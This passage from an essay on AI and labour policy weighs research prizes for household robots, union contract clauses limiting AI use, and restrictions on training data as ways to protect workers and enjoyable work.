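Prizes work better for goals that can be stated simply, such as a machine that washes, dries, folds and puts away a family's laundry for a month without help. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend competitive prizes modeled on DARPA, the US military's research agency, because ordinary public funding can protect weak ideas from competition. A prize also partly answers AEI's objection, because officials have to choose the chore but don't have to guess which technology will do it. Prizes may be politically difficult, though. China funds many competing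 firms and lets most of them fail, and Acemoglu and colleagues aren't sure American politics could tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

But the resulting robots would be general-purpose. A robot that learned from public recordings could work in a hotel as easily as in a family's home, and hotels would probably buy it first. A programme meant to spare parents the laundry might then put laundry workers out of a job. It also wouldn't keep AI out of art, because teaching AI to do chores doesn't remove its other abilities.

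### What a contract can protect

Unions can bargain over how employers use AI, regardless of what the AI can do. A contract might let screenwriters use a language model but forbid a studio from requiring it, or guarantee that a person writes the first draft. An actor might insist that a studio get her consent and pay her whenever it uses a copy of her voice. Clauses like these can protect a particular task, which a tax on software can't. They can also leave writers free to hand over to AI the parts they find tedious.

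Korinek and Stiglitz think unions and works councils, which represent employees inside a company, are well placed to judge how a technology affects their members. The 2023 strike shows that screenwriters cared enough about AI to stop working over it, but it doesn't show that contract terms preserve enjoyable work for long. Acemoglu and colleagues give one reason they might not. Managers in conflict with a union may automate to depend on it less, and higher pay makes automation more attractive. A union that keeps first drafts for its writers and wins a large pay rise could therefore give a studio two reasons to try to rely less on its members.

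General-purpose models make it easier to get around contracts that limit the use of AI. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and anyone else can use the same model to write a script or draw a cover. If audiences accept the results, the companies that signed will lose business to those that didn't. Book illustrators are in a weaker position than film writers because many of them work for many separate clients and have no single employer to bargain with. A contract therefore works best where a few companies control most of the work and audiences or distributors care who made it.

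### Limits on training data

Lawmakers and courts could instead restrict what developers use to train AI. Acemoglu and colleagues object to what they call "expertise theft", in which developers copy the work of writers, artists and translators without paying and sell a system that competes with them. They compare the practice to the early days of online music piracy, when technology moved faster than the law. They want a legal framework that gives people more control over their work and some payment for it, though they don't say that all AI training is theft. Gans interprets the proposal as stronger copyright enforcement.

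The argument for paying artists is that an illustrator whose covers were used to train a publisher's image generator has helped to build her own competitor for nothing. A fee would compensate her for lost income but wouldn't give her back the work of painting. To protect that work, she would need a right to refuse the use of her covers for training, and enough other artists would have to refuse as well. A developer could still train on older pictures whose copyright has expired, or pay artists who are willing to sell. Models already trained on her covers would remain in use unless a court ordered their withdrawal. If one country adopted a strict rule, developers might also move training to another.

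Acemoglu and colleagues want protection for employees whose bosses record their work to train a replacement, arguing that few people would willingly train an apprentice who was going to take their job. Such protection could even slow the automation of drudgery. A claims clerk has as much reason to want it as an illustrator, however much he dislikes filling out forms. But a developer would need recordings of his work to build a better tool for those forms. If the clerk could sell the recordings for enough to live on while he found another job, he might be glad to, though the illustrator might still refuse.
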